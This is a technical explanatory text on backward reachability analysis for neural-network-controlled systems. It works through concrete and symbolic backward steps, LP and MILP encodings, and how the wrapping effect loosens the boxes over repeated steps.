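# Loss of tightness in multi-step backward reachability for neural network controllers, and how symbolic steps restore it

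## Neural feedback loops and backward reachable sets

A neural feedback loop is a system whose next state depends on its current state and on a control that a neural network computes from that state. Drones and cars controlled by trained networks are examples. Such controllers do well on some tasks where classical control design struggles, but standard training does not guarantee that the vehicle will avoid hitting a wall. Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving such guarantees after training. While a simulation follows one run at a time, reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once, either forwards in time from the states where the system may start or backwards from a region it must not enter. For neural feedback loops, the backward direction is harder and researchers have studied it less. Neither direction is yet a routine industrial tool. Manganaris, Giammarino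 and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, found that most successful demonstrations of set-propagation methods were on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

### The system and its reachable sets

Time runs in discrete steps. The state x(t) is a list of n numbers, for instance positions and velocities, and it changes by the rule

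x(t+1) = p(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

The function p is the known dynamics, and the control u(t) is the output of the network π. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where f(x) = p(x, π(x)). In the simplest case the dynamics are linear, p(x, u) = Ax + Bu + c, and the network is the only nonlinear part of the loop.

Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, add two limits to this model. The control must lie in a set of allowed values, and the state must lie in a given operating region. The limit on the state matters more in the backward direction, because a dangerous region does not indicate which starting speeds are plausible. Without a cap on velocity, the backward sets could include distant starting points from which only an implausibly fast vehicle would arrive in time.

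The networks here are mostly ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry, except that the last layer omits the ReLU. Each ReLU unit is therefore either off, with output 0, or on, with its input passing through unchanged. As long as the same units stay on, π is an affine function of the state, but the number of on-off patterns can double with every added unit.

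Write X₀ for the set of initial states and T for the target set, which for safety purposes is a region that contains the danger. The forward reachable sets start at X₀ and push it through the loop:

R₀ = X₀, and Rₖ₊₁ = f(Rₖ).

The backward reachable sets start at T and collect predecessors:

B₀ = T, and Bₖ₊₁ = {x : f(x) is in Bₖ}.

So Bₖ contains exactly the states from which the controlled system is in T after k steps. Several papers, including one by Rober and colleagues, call this the backprojection set. They use "backreachable set" for the states from which some allowed control would reach the next set in one step, whether or not the network would apply that control. The backreachable set is larger and much easier to compute, since it does not involve the network.

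Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a ReLU-controlled system ever reaches a target if the number of steps is unlimited. They built a network with three inputs and three outputs that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer whose halting problem is undecidable. The dynamics in their proof only copy the control into the next state, so all of the difficulty comes from the network. If the number of steps is fixed and the dynamics are also piecewise linear, the problem becomes decidable, but it is NP-complete even for a single pass through a ReLU network with input and output sets described by linear constraints.

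Exact backward methods exist for piecewise-affine networks, and they enumerate every region on which the network is affine. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, point out that backward reachable sets are often non-convex and disconnected, which makes them awkward even to store. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm computes these sets directly. Practical tools compute bounds on them instead.

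### Why a network does not run backwards

For a system without a neural network, computing backward reachable sets can be as easy as computing forward ones. If x(t+1) = Ax(t) and A is invertible, the predecessors of a set are its image under A⁻¹. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) gives two reasons why this change of variables fails when the controller is a neural network.

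The activation function is one reason a network's input cannot always be determined from its output. ReLU maps every negative input to 0. For a single unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1), an output of 3 implies x = 2, but an output of 0 is consistent with every x ≤ 1/2, so the set of candidate inputs is already unbounded after one unit.

Leaky ReLU, a variant with a small slope for negative inputs, avoids this loss, but the weight matrices still may not be invertible. For example, a layer that adds its two inputs outputs 3 for (1, 2), (0, 3) and infinitely many other pairs. Some networks are designed to be invertible, but a safety method that required them would exclude most controllers people train.

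To avoid inverting the network, Everett et al. and Rober et al. first ignore it and use the control limits to find a region that the system must have come from. They then analyse the network in the forward direction on that region alone.

### Avoiding danger and reaching a goal

An over-approximation of Bₖ is a set that contains all of Bₖ and possibly more. If this set has no point in common with X₀, then no initial state is in Bₖ, so no run from X₀ can be in the target at step k. This safety check covers only one value of k, so certifying a ten-step horizon requires repeating it for every k from 0 to 10. It also applies to the model only at its time steps, not to what a physical vehicle does between them.

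If B₁ lies inside T, one backward step is enough to show that a system starting outside T never enters it, however long the horizon. Any state that reaches T in one step was already in T. Every state in B₂ reaches B₁, and therefore T, in one step, so B₂ lies inside B₁, and the same argument applies to every later set. Rober and colleagues used this on a linearised quadrotor with six state variables, where they could stop after one step because the first over-approximation fell inside the target set.

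If the over-approximation overlaps X₀, the safety check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain states that lead to the target or only states that the approximation added. In one passage, Rober and colleagues loosely describe over-approximations as a test of whether states are guaranteed to hit an obstacle. Their definition supports only the weaker claim that the approximation does not rule out a hit.

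Proving that the system reaches a goal, such as a charging dock T, requires the opposite kind of bound. An under-approximation of Bₖ contains only states that reach T after k steps, though it may omit some of them. If it covers all of X₀, every run from X₀ reaches the dock. Everett and colleagues computed such under-approximations for linear dynamics in 2021, and *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) extended the idea to nonlinear dynamics. The two bounds can't be swapped, because an over-approximation for the dock may include states that miss it, and an under-approximation for an obstacle may omit states that lead to a crash.

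The distinction matters more under disturbances such as wind, because one state then has several possible successors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) separates the states that may reach the target under some disturbance from those that must reach it under every disturbance. Proving that the system avoids danger requires an over-approximation of the "may" set, while proving that it reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the "must" set. The following chapters deal with avoiding danger, so they use over-approximations.

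### A robot with two ways round an obstacle

Forward analysis can also prove safety, by showing that no forward set touches the obstacle, and it usually takes less computation. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives a case where forward analysis fails and the backward check succeeds, and a longer paper by Rober and colleagues works through the case in more detail.

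The system is a ground robot in the plane. Its state x is its position, its control u is a velocity, and its position after each one-second step is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The obstacle is at the origin, inside a target square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes. The controller is a ReLU network with two layers of ten units, trained on 100,000 samples of a hand-written steering rule that pushes the robot upwards if it is above the horizontal axis and downwards if it is below.

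The robot first starts somewhere in a square of side 1 centred on (−5, 1). Every start is above the horizontal axis, so all runs pass over the top of the obstacle, the forward boxes stay close around them, and forward analysis certifies safety. The researchers then move the square's centre down to (−5, 0). Under the steering rule, a robot at (−5, 0.1) moves in one step to about (−4.4, 0.57), while one at (−5, −0.1) moves to about (−4.4, −0.57). Two robots that started 0.2 apart are now more than 1.1 apart, and a single forward box has to contain both of them and every position in between. As the two streams of runs separate, the boxes widen to span both, and they cover the obstacle by the time they reach it. The analysis therefore reports a possible collision, although both streams go safely round.

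Splitting the starting square could help in principle, but the split would have to follow the exact line where the trained network switches from up to down. Rober and colleagues consider this hard to achieve in practice.

Backward analysis avoids the fork because the controller pushes the robot away from the obstacle, so few states lead into it, and those that do lie nearby. The backward boxes stayed close to the target square and never touched the starting square, which certified safety over the horizon. The computation took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the forward one. With a second, faulty controller that steered some states towards the origin, the backward boxes grew until they included the starting square, and the check correctly did not certify safety.

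This example of one robot favours the backward direction because the runs split as they move forward, so it is limited evidence for backward analysis in general. A controller that drew many scattered states together into the target would cause the same problem in reverse, because one backward box would have to cover all of them.

### Boxes, tightness and false alarms

A box is an axis-aligned hyperrectangle, defined by a lower and an upper bound on each state variable. A box in n dimensions takes 2n numbers to store, and two boxes are disjoint if their intervals are disjoint on any one axis, so the safety check takes very little computation. Computing a box also takes less work than computing an arbitrary non-convex set, because an optimiser only has to find the minimum and maximum of each variable. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, say that many methods look for the best member of a fixed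 family of shapes, such as boxes or ellipsoids, for the sake of speed.

The best member here is the tightest box, the smallest one that contains the true set. A computed box is tight if it is not much bigger than that. Rober and colleagues measure the difference for two-dimensional systems as

error = (area of the computed box − area of the tightest box) / area of the tightest box,

with an estimate of the tightest box from many simulated runs. An error of 0 means that no smaller box would do, and an error of 1 means twice the necessary area. The measure compares boxes with boxes. If the true set is a thin diagonal sliver, even an error of 0 leaves a box that is mostly empty. This leftover is the shape error, and it is separate from the accumulated error that builds up as a tool computes each box from the last.

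Loose bounds never make a safety certificate wrong, but they make it harder to get one. Suppose the states that lead into an obstacle in four steps lie between −3 and 1 along some axis, and the vehicle starts between −5.5 and −4.5. A computed interval from −4 to 1.5 doesn't overlap the starting positions, so the vehicle is safe at that step. An interval from −5 to 2 is also a valid bound, but it does overlap them. Unless another axis separates the boxes, this causes a false alarm about a safe controller. Everett and colleagues make the same point for forward sets, noting that tighter bounds reduce the chance that verification fails on a system that meets its specification.

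The minima and maxima come from two standard kinds of optimisation problem. A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear equations and inequalities, and solvers handle large ones quickly. An LP cannot represent a ReLU exactly, so the analyst replaces it with a relaxation, a pair of straight lines that bound it from above and below on a stated region. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also allows variables that take only whole values. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record whether a unit is off or on, which lets the MILP represent the network exactly, but solving it requires a search over on-off patterns that can grow exponentially. Rober and colleagues use LPs with a relaxed network when the dynamics are linear. For nonlinear dynamics they use MILPs, with the network exact and piecewise-linear bounds around the dynamics. In both cases the constraints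 admit every state that leads to the target, and perhaps some others, so the box is sure to contain the true set.

To go back more than one time step, a tool can use concrete or symbolic steps. A concrete step computes the box for one time step from the neighbouring box alone, with one copy of the system's equations. A symbolic step computes a box several time steps away and keeps all the intermediate equations as constraints in one problem.

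## One concrete backward step

Let S be the box from which a concrete step starts. For the first step back, S is the target T itself. In the shorter of their two papers, Rober and colleagues gave the step for linear dynamics and named it BReach-LP. The longer paper by Rober and colleagues adds BReach-MILP, a version for nonlinear dynamics. Both go through the same stages:

1. Bound the dynamics by simpler functions, if they are nonlinear.
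2. Compute a box around the backreachable set from the control limits, ignoring the network.
3. Encode the network as constraints that hold on that box.
4. Minimise and maximise each state variable over the states that lead into S.

A system with one state variable is enough to follow the calculation. Let the next state be

x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x).

The dynamics are x' = x + u, and the network is a single ReLU unit with output weight −0.5. The operating region is [−4, 4], so the control lies in [−2, 0]. The target is [−1, 1]. Negative states stay where they are and positive states halve, so exactly the states in [−1, 2] enter the target in one step. We couldn't read off the exact set this way for a network with many units, but here we can use it to see how much each stage adds.

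### A first box from the control limits

The first pass of optimisation considers every pair of a state x and a control u that satisfies

p(x, u) ∈ S, u ∈ U, x ∈ X,

where U is the set of allowed controls and X is the operating region. For each of the n state variables, a solver finds the smallest and the largest value among these pairs. The 2n results are the sides of a box R around the backreachable set. If the dynamics are linear and S, U and X are boxes, every one of these problems is an LP.

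In the example, x + u must lie between −1 and 1, with u between −2 and 0. The smallest possible x is −1, with u = 0, and the largest is 3, with u = −2. So R = [−1, 3].

R is usually much larger than the set of states the network actually drives into the target. In the example, R contains x = 3, but the network's control there is −1.5, which takes the system to 1.5 and misses the target. R is still useful because it provides the bounded region needed to relax the network. No straight line stays above ReLU for all inputs, since it would need a slope of at least 1 on the far right and at most 0 on the far left.

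### The second pass, and why its box is safe

The second pass replaces the free choice of control by constraints that describe the network. It considers the states x that satisfy

x ∈ R, x' ∈ S, x' is a possible successor of x,

where "possible" means permitted by the bounds on the network or on the dynamics. The solver again minimises and maximises each state variable. One step therefore takes two optimisations per state variable in each pass, or 4n in total, which is 24 for the quadrotor with six state variables. The formula in Rober and colleagues gives 2n per step because it counts only the second pass. The problems within a pass share their constraints and differ only in which variable they minimise or maximise.

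The resulting box contains the true set, meaning every state x that the real controller sends into S. For any such x, the control π(x) is within the limits, so the first pass includes x in R. The bounds on the network and the dynamics hold on R, so they allow the real successor of x, and x satisfies every constraint of the second pass. Each variable of x therefore lies between the computed minimum and maximum. This argument fails if the network can output a control outside U and nothing clips it, because the first pass may then discard states that lead to the target.

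Sometimes the constraints have no solution, which proves that the controller sends no state into S. All earlier backward reachable sets are then empty too, so the analysis can stop.

### Linear dynamics: straight-line bounds on the network

With linear dynamics only the network needs a relaxation. Rober and colleagues obtain it from CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. For inputs in a given box, CROWN computes two affine functions with

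π^L(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ π^U(x).

The construction starts with single units. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and h. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on, and if h ≤ 0 it is always off, so neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < h, the upper bound is the line that joins the two ends of the graph,

ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

and the lower bound is a line az through the origin, with a between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 when h ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which makes the area between the line and the ReLU as small as possible.

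CROWN bounds a whole network by working from the output back to the input. The output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. To bound it from above, CROWN replaces each unit with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is an affine function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the substitution until the bound depends only on the state. It gets the values of l and h by first running the same procedure on the earlier layers. For m layers of w units, the computation grows as m²w³. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

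The constraints of the second pass are now all linear:

Ax + Bu + c ∈ S, π^L(x) ≤ u ≤ π^U(x), x ∈ R.

In the example l = −1 and h = 3, so

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1) on [−1, 3].

Multiplying by the output weight −0.5 swaps the two sides and gives the bounds on the control:

−0.375(x + 1) ≤ u ≤ −0.5x.

The largest x comes from the lowest permitted control. With that control, x + u = 0.625x − 0.375. This must be at most 1, so x ≤ 2.2. The real control at x = 2.2 is −1.1, which takes the system to 1.1, just outside the target. The relaxation also permits −1.2, which takes it to 1.

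At the other end, the condition x ∈ R keeps x from going below −1. Without it, the LP's minimum would be −2, because the lower line x is negative for negative states and so allows a positive control, which the real network never outputs. The final box, [−1, 2.2], is 0.2 longer than the true set. With lengths in place of areas, its error in the measure from the previous section is about 0.07, compared with about 0.33 for R.

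### Nonlinear dynamics: an exact network in a MILP

BReach-MILP reverses the division of labour, with an exact network and approximate dynamics. Its encoding of the network comes from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For a unit with input z between l and h and output r, they write

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ h·b, r ≤ z − l(1 − b), b ∈ {0, 1}.

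If b = 0, the first and third constraints force r = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If b = 1, the second and fourth force r = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. Together, the two cases describe the ReLU exactly.

In the example, setting b = 1 gives x' = 0.5x, so x can be at most 2, and setting b = 0 gives x' = x, so x must be at least −1. The MILP returns the true set [−1, 2]. If b may take any value from 0 to 1, the third and fourth constraints together give r ≤ 0.75(x + 1), which is CROWN's upper line. Tjeng and colleagues note that relaxing b in this way produces a known convex relaxation of the ReLU. This relaxation keeps both lower bounds, 0 and z, whereas CROWN keeps only one of them for each unit. The LP's answer includes an extra 0.2 because the relaxation does not fix the unit as either on or off.

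An exact encoding would also work with linear dynamics, but Rober and colleagues relax the network there to keep the problems fast to solve. The MILP needs b only for units whose input can have either sign, so a smaller region usually means a shorter search. Tjeng and colleagues found that computing l and h for an image classifier over the whole input space, instead of the region in question, raised the mean time to solve the main problem from 0.08 to 56 seconds. The shorter search is a second reason to compute R first in BReach-MILP, even though the encoding is exact on any region where l and h are valid.

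BReach-LP works with any activation function that CROWN can bound, including smooth ones such as tanh and sigmoid, whereas BReach-MILP requires piecewise-linear ones such as ReLU and leaky ReLU.

### Piecewise-linear bounds on the dynamics

A MILP cannot contain a sine or a product of two variables, so BReach-MILP replaces the dynamics with bounds from *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021). *OVERT* developed these bounds for forward reachability, but they also work backward because they only describe which states x' can follow a state x.

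OVERT first rewrites the dynamics as a chain of simple equations. In a nonlinear version of the ground robot, for example, the controls are a speed v and a heading θ, and the horizontal position changes by v·cos θ. OVERT introduces one new variable for cos θ and another for its product with v. It turns the product into a function of sums through the identity

a·b = exp(log a + log b),

after shifting and scaling both factors so that they are positive. At the end every nonlinear equation involves a function of a single variable, such as cos, exp or log.

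OVERT then bounds each of these functions from above and below by connected straight segments. Where the function is convex (curves upwards), a segment between two points on the graph lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Where it is concave, the tangent lies above and the segment below. OVERT places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the function f and the bound. For the upper bound on a convex stretch, this requires the slope of f at each breakpoint to equal the slope of the line between the two neighbouring breakpoints.

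A single segment joining the endpoints of f(x) = x² on [−1, 2] lies up to 2.25 above the curve. With two segments, the best breakpoint is the midpoint, 0.5, and the largest gap falls to about 0.56. More segments give tighter bounds but usually require more variables restricted to 0 or 1. Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%, and found that solving times depended much more on the variables from the network than on those from the dynamics.

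They also move every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small amount to protect against rounding errors. This margin is 0.01 in their pendulum example, where the only nonlinear term is the sine of the angle.

BReach-MILP bounds the dynamics twice, once over the whole operating region to compute R and again over R before the second pass. A scalar example without any control shows why. Let x' = x², with operating region [0, 2] and target [0, 1], so that the true set is also [0, 1]. Two tangents, at x = 0 and x = 2, give the lower bound

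x² ≥ max(0, 4x − 4).

The relaxed system can enter the target whenever 4x − 4 ≤ 1, so the first pass returns [0, 1.25]. The second pass uses tangents at the endpoints of this smaller interval. The tangent at 1.25 is 2.5x − 1.5625, so the second pass returns [0, 1.025]. The safety margin would make both intervals slightly larger. The second pass also needs fewer constraints because it bounds the dynamics over a smaller region.

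*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane et al., 2025) keeps OVERT's bounds on single-variable functions but combines them without linking them through extra variables. It computes lower and upper values of the whole expression, such as v·cos θ, at grid points and fills the space between the points with flat pieces. This method was also developed for forward reachability, and FABRIC uses the enclosures in its backward step.

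### Where the slack comes from

In the linear version the dynamics are exact, so within the optimisation all the slack comes from the network. The amount of slack depends on how far the straight lines are from the real controller, which depends on the size of R. Suppose the analyst in the scalar example knows only that the control lies in [−10, 0], and widens the operating region to [−20, 20] to match. Then R becomes [−1, 11], the upper line on the ReLU becomes steeper, and the final box grows from [−1, 2.2] to about [−1, 2.69], although the controller is the same. Akinwande and colleagues criticise the method of Rober and colleagues for relying on tight control bounds, which are often hard to obtain in practice.

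Networks with several outputs add another kind of slack. CROWN bounds each output separately, so the LP may combine a high value of one with a low value of another even if the two always rise together.

FABRIC needs no control limits. It runs the second pass over the operating region, takes the resulting box as the new region, and repeats. Discarding the states outside each box is safe because the box contains every state that leads into S. The idea comes from DRIP, an earlier CROWN-based algorithm for linear dynamics, and Akinwande and colleagues extended it to nonlinear dynamics. In their experiments, they stopped when a round shrank the box's volume by less than 1%, or after ten rounds.

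Repeating the step with CROWN's lines works well in the scalar example if it starts from R = [−1, 3]. The upper end drops from 2.2 to about 2.05 and then 2.01, approaching the correct value of 2. If it starts from the operating region [−4, 4] with no control limits, the box approaches [−2, 2] and the lower end never reaches −1. The line below the ReLU still allows positive controls at negative states, and shrinking the region doesn't fix this as long as the rule for a selects the same line. So repetition can remove much of the slack, but the control limits may still tighten the box in a way that repetition can't. Rober and colleagues reduce the slack differently, by splitting R and relaxing the network on each part separately.

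In the nonlinear version, the network adds no slack, and the main source of slack is the gap between the dynamics and their piecewise-linear bounds. OVERT's chain of equations can produce more slack than you would expect from the individual gaps, because it bounds cos θ and sin θ separately. The solver may therefore choose a pair of values that no single heading produces.

The solver itself adds a little looseness. A MILP solver keeps the best solution it has found and a proven bound on the optimal value. Only the proven bound is safe to use as the side of a box, and Sidrane et al. and Akinwande et al. both use it. In Sidrane et al.'s forward computations, the gap between the best solution's value and the bound was small.

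Both versions still have the shape error, which is zero in the scalar example because the true set is an interval. The last source of slack is extra states in S. The first step back has none, because S is the target. In every later concrete step, S is a box that an earlier step computed, and the constraints treat any extra states in it as if they led to the target.

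## How error builds up over repeated concrete steps

To go back several steps, a tool can repeat the concrete step, each time using the previous box as the new S. The boxes stay valid because if one contains every state that enters T in k steps, the next contains every state that leads into that box, and therefore every state that enters T in k + 1 steps. But S also includes extra points from which the controlled system misses T, and the next box has to contain the states that lead to those points as well.

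*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) describes the same mechanism in the forward direction. The first forward box contains states that the system cannot reach, and the second box must also contain the successors of those states. In both directions, the error accumulates even if every step returns the smallest possible box for its input.

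### A problem from interval arithmetic

The problem is older than neural feedback loops and comes from interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers so that the result is certain to contain the right answer. In the 1960s, Ramon Moore and others used it to put guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations, moving a box of possible states forward one short time step at a time. Moore observed that the boxes could become far too large even on simple problems.

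Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, name two main sources of such overestimation. One is the dependency problem. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic evaluates x − x as [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. The other is the wrapping effect, which comes from enclosing a set that is not a box in a new box at every step.

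Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, explains why the loss compounds. Enclosing a set in a box adds excess proportional to the set's size. If a method alternates between mapping and boxing, the excess from each round enlarges the set boxed in the next, so the excess can grow exponentially. According to Kühn, this gave interval methods a lasting bad reputation among dynamical systems researchers.

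Kühn's example is a repeated 45-degree rotation of a square centred on the origin with its sides parallel to the axes. After one rotation the square stands on a corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Rotating that box and enclosing the result in a new box gives one twice as wide as the original, although two rotations map the original square onto itself. After eight rotations, a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

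Manganaris and colleagues report that early forward tools for neural feedback loops, which passed a set through the network and then through the dynamics, often suffered from rapidly compounding errors. They attribute this to the wrapping effect and cite a paper on it by Arnold Neumaier in *Validation Numerics* (1993).

### The growth formula for linear systems

For a linear closed loop we can write down both the concrete boxes and the tightest ones. Let x' = Mx with M an invertible matrix, and let the target be a box centred on the origin with half-widths r₁, …, rₙ. The states one step back are the points M⁻¹z with z in the target. The i-th coordinate of such a point is

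(M⁻¹)ᵢ₁z₁ + … + (M⁻¹)ᵢₙzₙ.

It is largest when each zⱼ is at the end of its range that makes its term positive, and then its value is |(M⁻¹)ᵢ₁|r₁ + … + |(M⁻¹)ᵢₙ|rₙ. So the smallest box has half-widths |M⁻¹| r, where |M⁻¹| is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The next concrete step applies the same rule to this box. After k concrete steps the half-widths are

|M⁻¹|ᵏ r.

The true set after k steps is the image of the target under M⁻ᵏ. Applying the argument to that matrix gives the half-widths of the tightest box,

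|M⁻ᵏ| r.

The two formulas differ only in whether the absolute values are taken before or after the multiplication. Each entry of M⁻² is a sum of products of entries of M⁻¹, and products with opposite signs partly cancel. In |M⁻¹|² no product is negative, so nothing cancels. Every entry of |M⁻¹|ᵏ is therefore at least as large as the matching entry of |M⁻ᵏ|, and the accumulated error of a linear system comes entirely from these lost cancellations. If the target is not centred on the origin, the centre of the box moves by the exact linear rule and the half-widths follow the same formulas.

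The forward tool *POLAR-Express* (2023) uses this difference. For a chain of linear maps, it multiplies the matrices first and computes a box only at the end, which gives a tight result. Symbolic steps apply the same idea to a whole closed loop.

### A double integrator over four steps

A double integrator is a vehicle on a line, with position x and velocity v, whose control u is its acceleration. With a time step of one second,

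x' = x + v + 0.5u, v' = v + u.

This example uses the controller u = −0.5x − v and the target square [−1, 1]², with no limits on the state or the control. The controller is linear, but a ReLU network with two hidden units computes it exactly, because any number w equals ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w). With an exact encoding of that network, each concrete step returns the smallest box around the states that lead into S, so all the looseness in this example is accumulated error.

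Substituting the control gives x' = 0.75x + 0.5v and v' = −0.5x, so

M = [[0.75, 0.5], [−0.5, 0]] and M⁻¹ = [[0, −2], [2, 3]].

The table gives the half-widths in x and v. The last column is the area error as Rober and colleagues define it.

| Steps back | Concrete box | Tightest box | Area error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | (2, 5) | 0 |
| 2 | (10, 19) | (10, 11) | 0.73 |
| 3 | (38, 77) | (22, 13) | 9.2 |
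| 4 | (154, 307) | (26, 17) | 106 |

There is no error after one step, since the target really is a box. The trouble starts with the corners of the first computed box. Write (x₀, v₀) for a state in the target, (x₁, v₁) for the state one step before it, and (x₂, v₂) for the state two steps before. Then

x₁ = −2v₀ and v₁ = 2x₀ + 3v₀.

A state with x₁ = 2 requires v₀ = −1, so v₁ must lie between −5 and −1. Physically, a vehicle to the right of the target has to be moving left to get there. The box limits x₁ to at most 2 and v₁ to at most 5 separately, so it also contains the state (2, 5), where the vehicle is to the right of the target and moving quickly away from it. From there the system goes to (4, −1), outside the target.

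The second concrete step treats (2, 5) as a state to be reached. Its only predecessor is (−10, 19), which is why the second box extends to a velocity of 19. The correct limit follows from

v₂ = 2x₁ + 3v₁ = −4v₀ + 6x₀ + 9v₀ = 6x₀ + 5v₀,

which is at most 11. The terms −4v₀ and 9v₀ partly cancel because x₁ and v₁ depend on the same v₀. The concrete step has only the two separate ranges, so it adds 4, 6 and 9.

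This error is enough to cause false alarms. Suppose the vehicle starts near x = 0 with a velocity between 14 and 16. It can't be in the target after two or three steps, because the tightest boxes for those steps reach velocities of only 11 and 13. The concrete boxes reach 19 and 77 and overlap the starting states at both steps.

### How fast the gap grows

Over many steps, the growth of each sequence of boxes depends on the spectral radius of its matrix, the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. Nedialkov and Jackson took this approach to the wrapping effect in differential equations, linking it to the stability of the interval method so that they could use eigenvalues instead of complicated geometric arguments.

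In the example, |M⁻¹| has eigenvalues 4 and −1, and the concrete half-widths are close to 0.6·4ᵏ and 1.2·4ᵏ from the second step on. The eigenvalues of M⁻¹ are complex with absolute value 2, so the tightest boxes grow by an average factor of 2 per step in the long run. Their growth is uneven because, in suitable coordinates, M⁻¹ rotates the set by about 41 degrees and scales it by 2, and how well an axis-aligned box fits depends on the set's orientation. Between the third and fourth steps, the tightest box barely grows, while the concrete box becomes four times as wide in both directions. In the long run, the ratio of the concrete width to the tightest width doubles per step on average in each variable. After ten steps, the concrete box is about 395 times too wide in position and 450 times too wide in velocity.

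Some of the growth in backward boxes is real. This controller is stable, so it brings the vehicle towards the origin and in the long run halves its distance with each step. The region from which the vehicle reaches the target must therefore double with each step backwards. The growth of the boxes alone is not enough to work out how much of it is accumulated error.

Kühn compares the growth rates for boxes of fixed proportions. If T is the matrix that maps the set at each step and ‖·‖ is the largest row sum of absolute values, the enclosures grow as ‖T‖ⁿ, while the true sets grow no faster than ‖Tⁿ‖. Here ‖M⁻¹‖ = 5, so a tool restricted to squares would lose even more tightness than one that allows rectangles. Changing the units of position or velocity doesn't help, because rescaling an axis leaves the eigenvalues of |M⁻¹| unchanged.

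Kühn also points out that the wrapping effect can be completely unrelated to the stability of the system. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) makes this precise for forward iterations x(n+1) = Ax(n) + b. These converge in exact arithmetic if the spectral radius of A is below 1, but they may diverge in interval arithmetic, in particular if the spectral radius of |A| is above 1. The double integrator is a borderline case in the forward direction, because M has spectral radius 0.5 and |M| has spectral radius 1. If the vehicle starts in [−1, 1]², the true forward sets shrink towards the origin, but the concrete forward boxes settle at half-widths of 1.2 and 0.6, so they could not be used to prove that the vehicle comes to rest.

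Some systems lose nothing. If all entries of M⁻¹ are zero or positive, there are no opposite signs to cancel, and the two formulas agree. The same holds if reversing the direction of some axes makes all the entries non-negative. The double integrator with its control switched off is such a case. One step back, it has

x = x' − v', v = v',

and measuring velocity in the opposite direction turns the minus sign into a plus. Its concrete boxes are the tightest boxes at every step, even though the true sets are slanted and fill only part of them. In this example it is the feedback controller that brings in the cancellations. I would expect this to be common, since a stabilising controller works by making velocity counteract position, but how much is lost depends on the particular matrix and on the axes in which the analyst describes the state.

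### Larger boxes also loosen the bounds

So far each step was exact for the box it started from. This is no longer true when the network or the dynamics are relaxed. A larger box S then usually also makes the bounds looser, because they have to hold over a larger region R. The looser bounds add more slack to the next box, which enlarges the region for the step after that.

The two-unit network from the double integrator shows the size of the effect. Let w = −0.5x − v, and suppose that w lies between −h and h on the region in question. Applying CROWN's lines to both units of u = ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w) gives

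1.5w − 0.5h ≤ u ≤ 1.5w + 0.5h.

The true control is w, but the relaxation leaves a band of width h around it. On the first box back, with half-widths (2, 5), h is 1 + 5 = 6. On the third concrete box, h is 19 + 77 = 96, compared with 11 + 13 = 24 on the tightest box for the same step, so the accumulated error has made the relaxation of the network four times as loose. A tool that used these bounds in place of the exact network would produce larger boxes than those in the table, unless limits on the control or the state cut them off.

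For this network the slack is proportional to the size of the region, but for smooth terms in the dynamics it grows faster. The chord of x² over an interval of width d lies up to d²/4 above the graph, so doubling the width quadruples the gap. Suppose each step back in a scalar system doubles the half-width w of an interval, and the relaxation adds another 0.05w². Starting from 1, the half-widths are about 2.05, 4.3, 9.5, 23.7 and 75.3, while exact steps would give 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The excess is 2.5% after one step and 135% after five, and none of it comes from the wrapping effect, because the true sets are intervals.

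The growth of the boxes also increases BReach-MILP's solving time, because a larger region usually requires more 0–1 variables for the ReLU units and for OVERT's segments.

Work on forward reachability describes the same feedback. According to *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), interval estimates become overly conservative as the uncertain sets grow, and the error can compound significantly in a closed loop. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) quantifies the first effect for a network alone. It defines the excess width as the width of the computed output interval minus the width of the network's true output range, and proves an upper limit on it. For a fixed network, the only way to lower this limit is to shrink the input box. The theorem applies to plain interval arithmetic, and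 a better relaxation can reduce the excess width on the same box.

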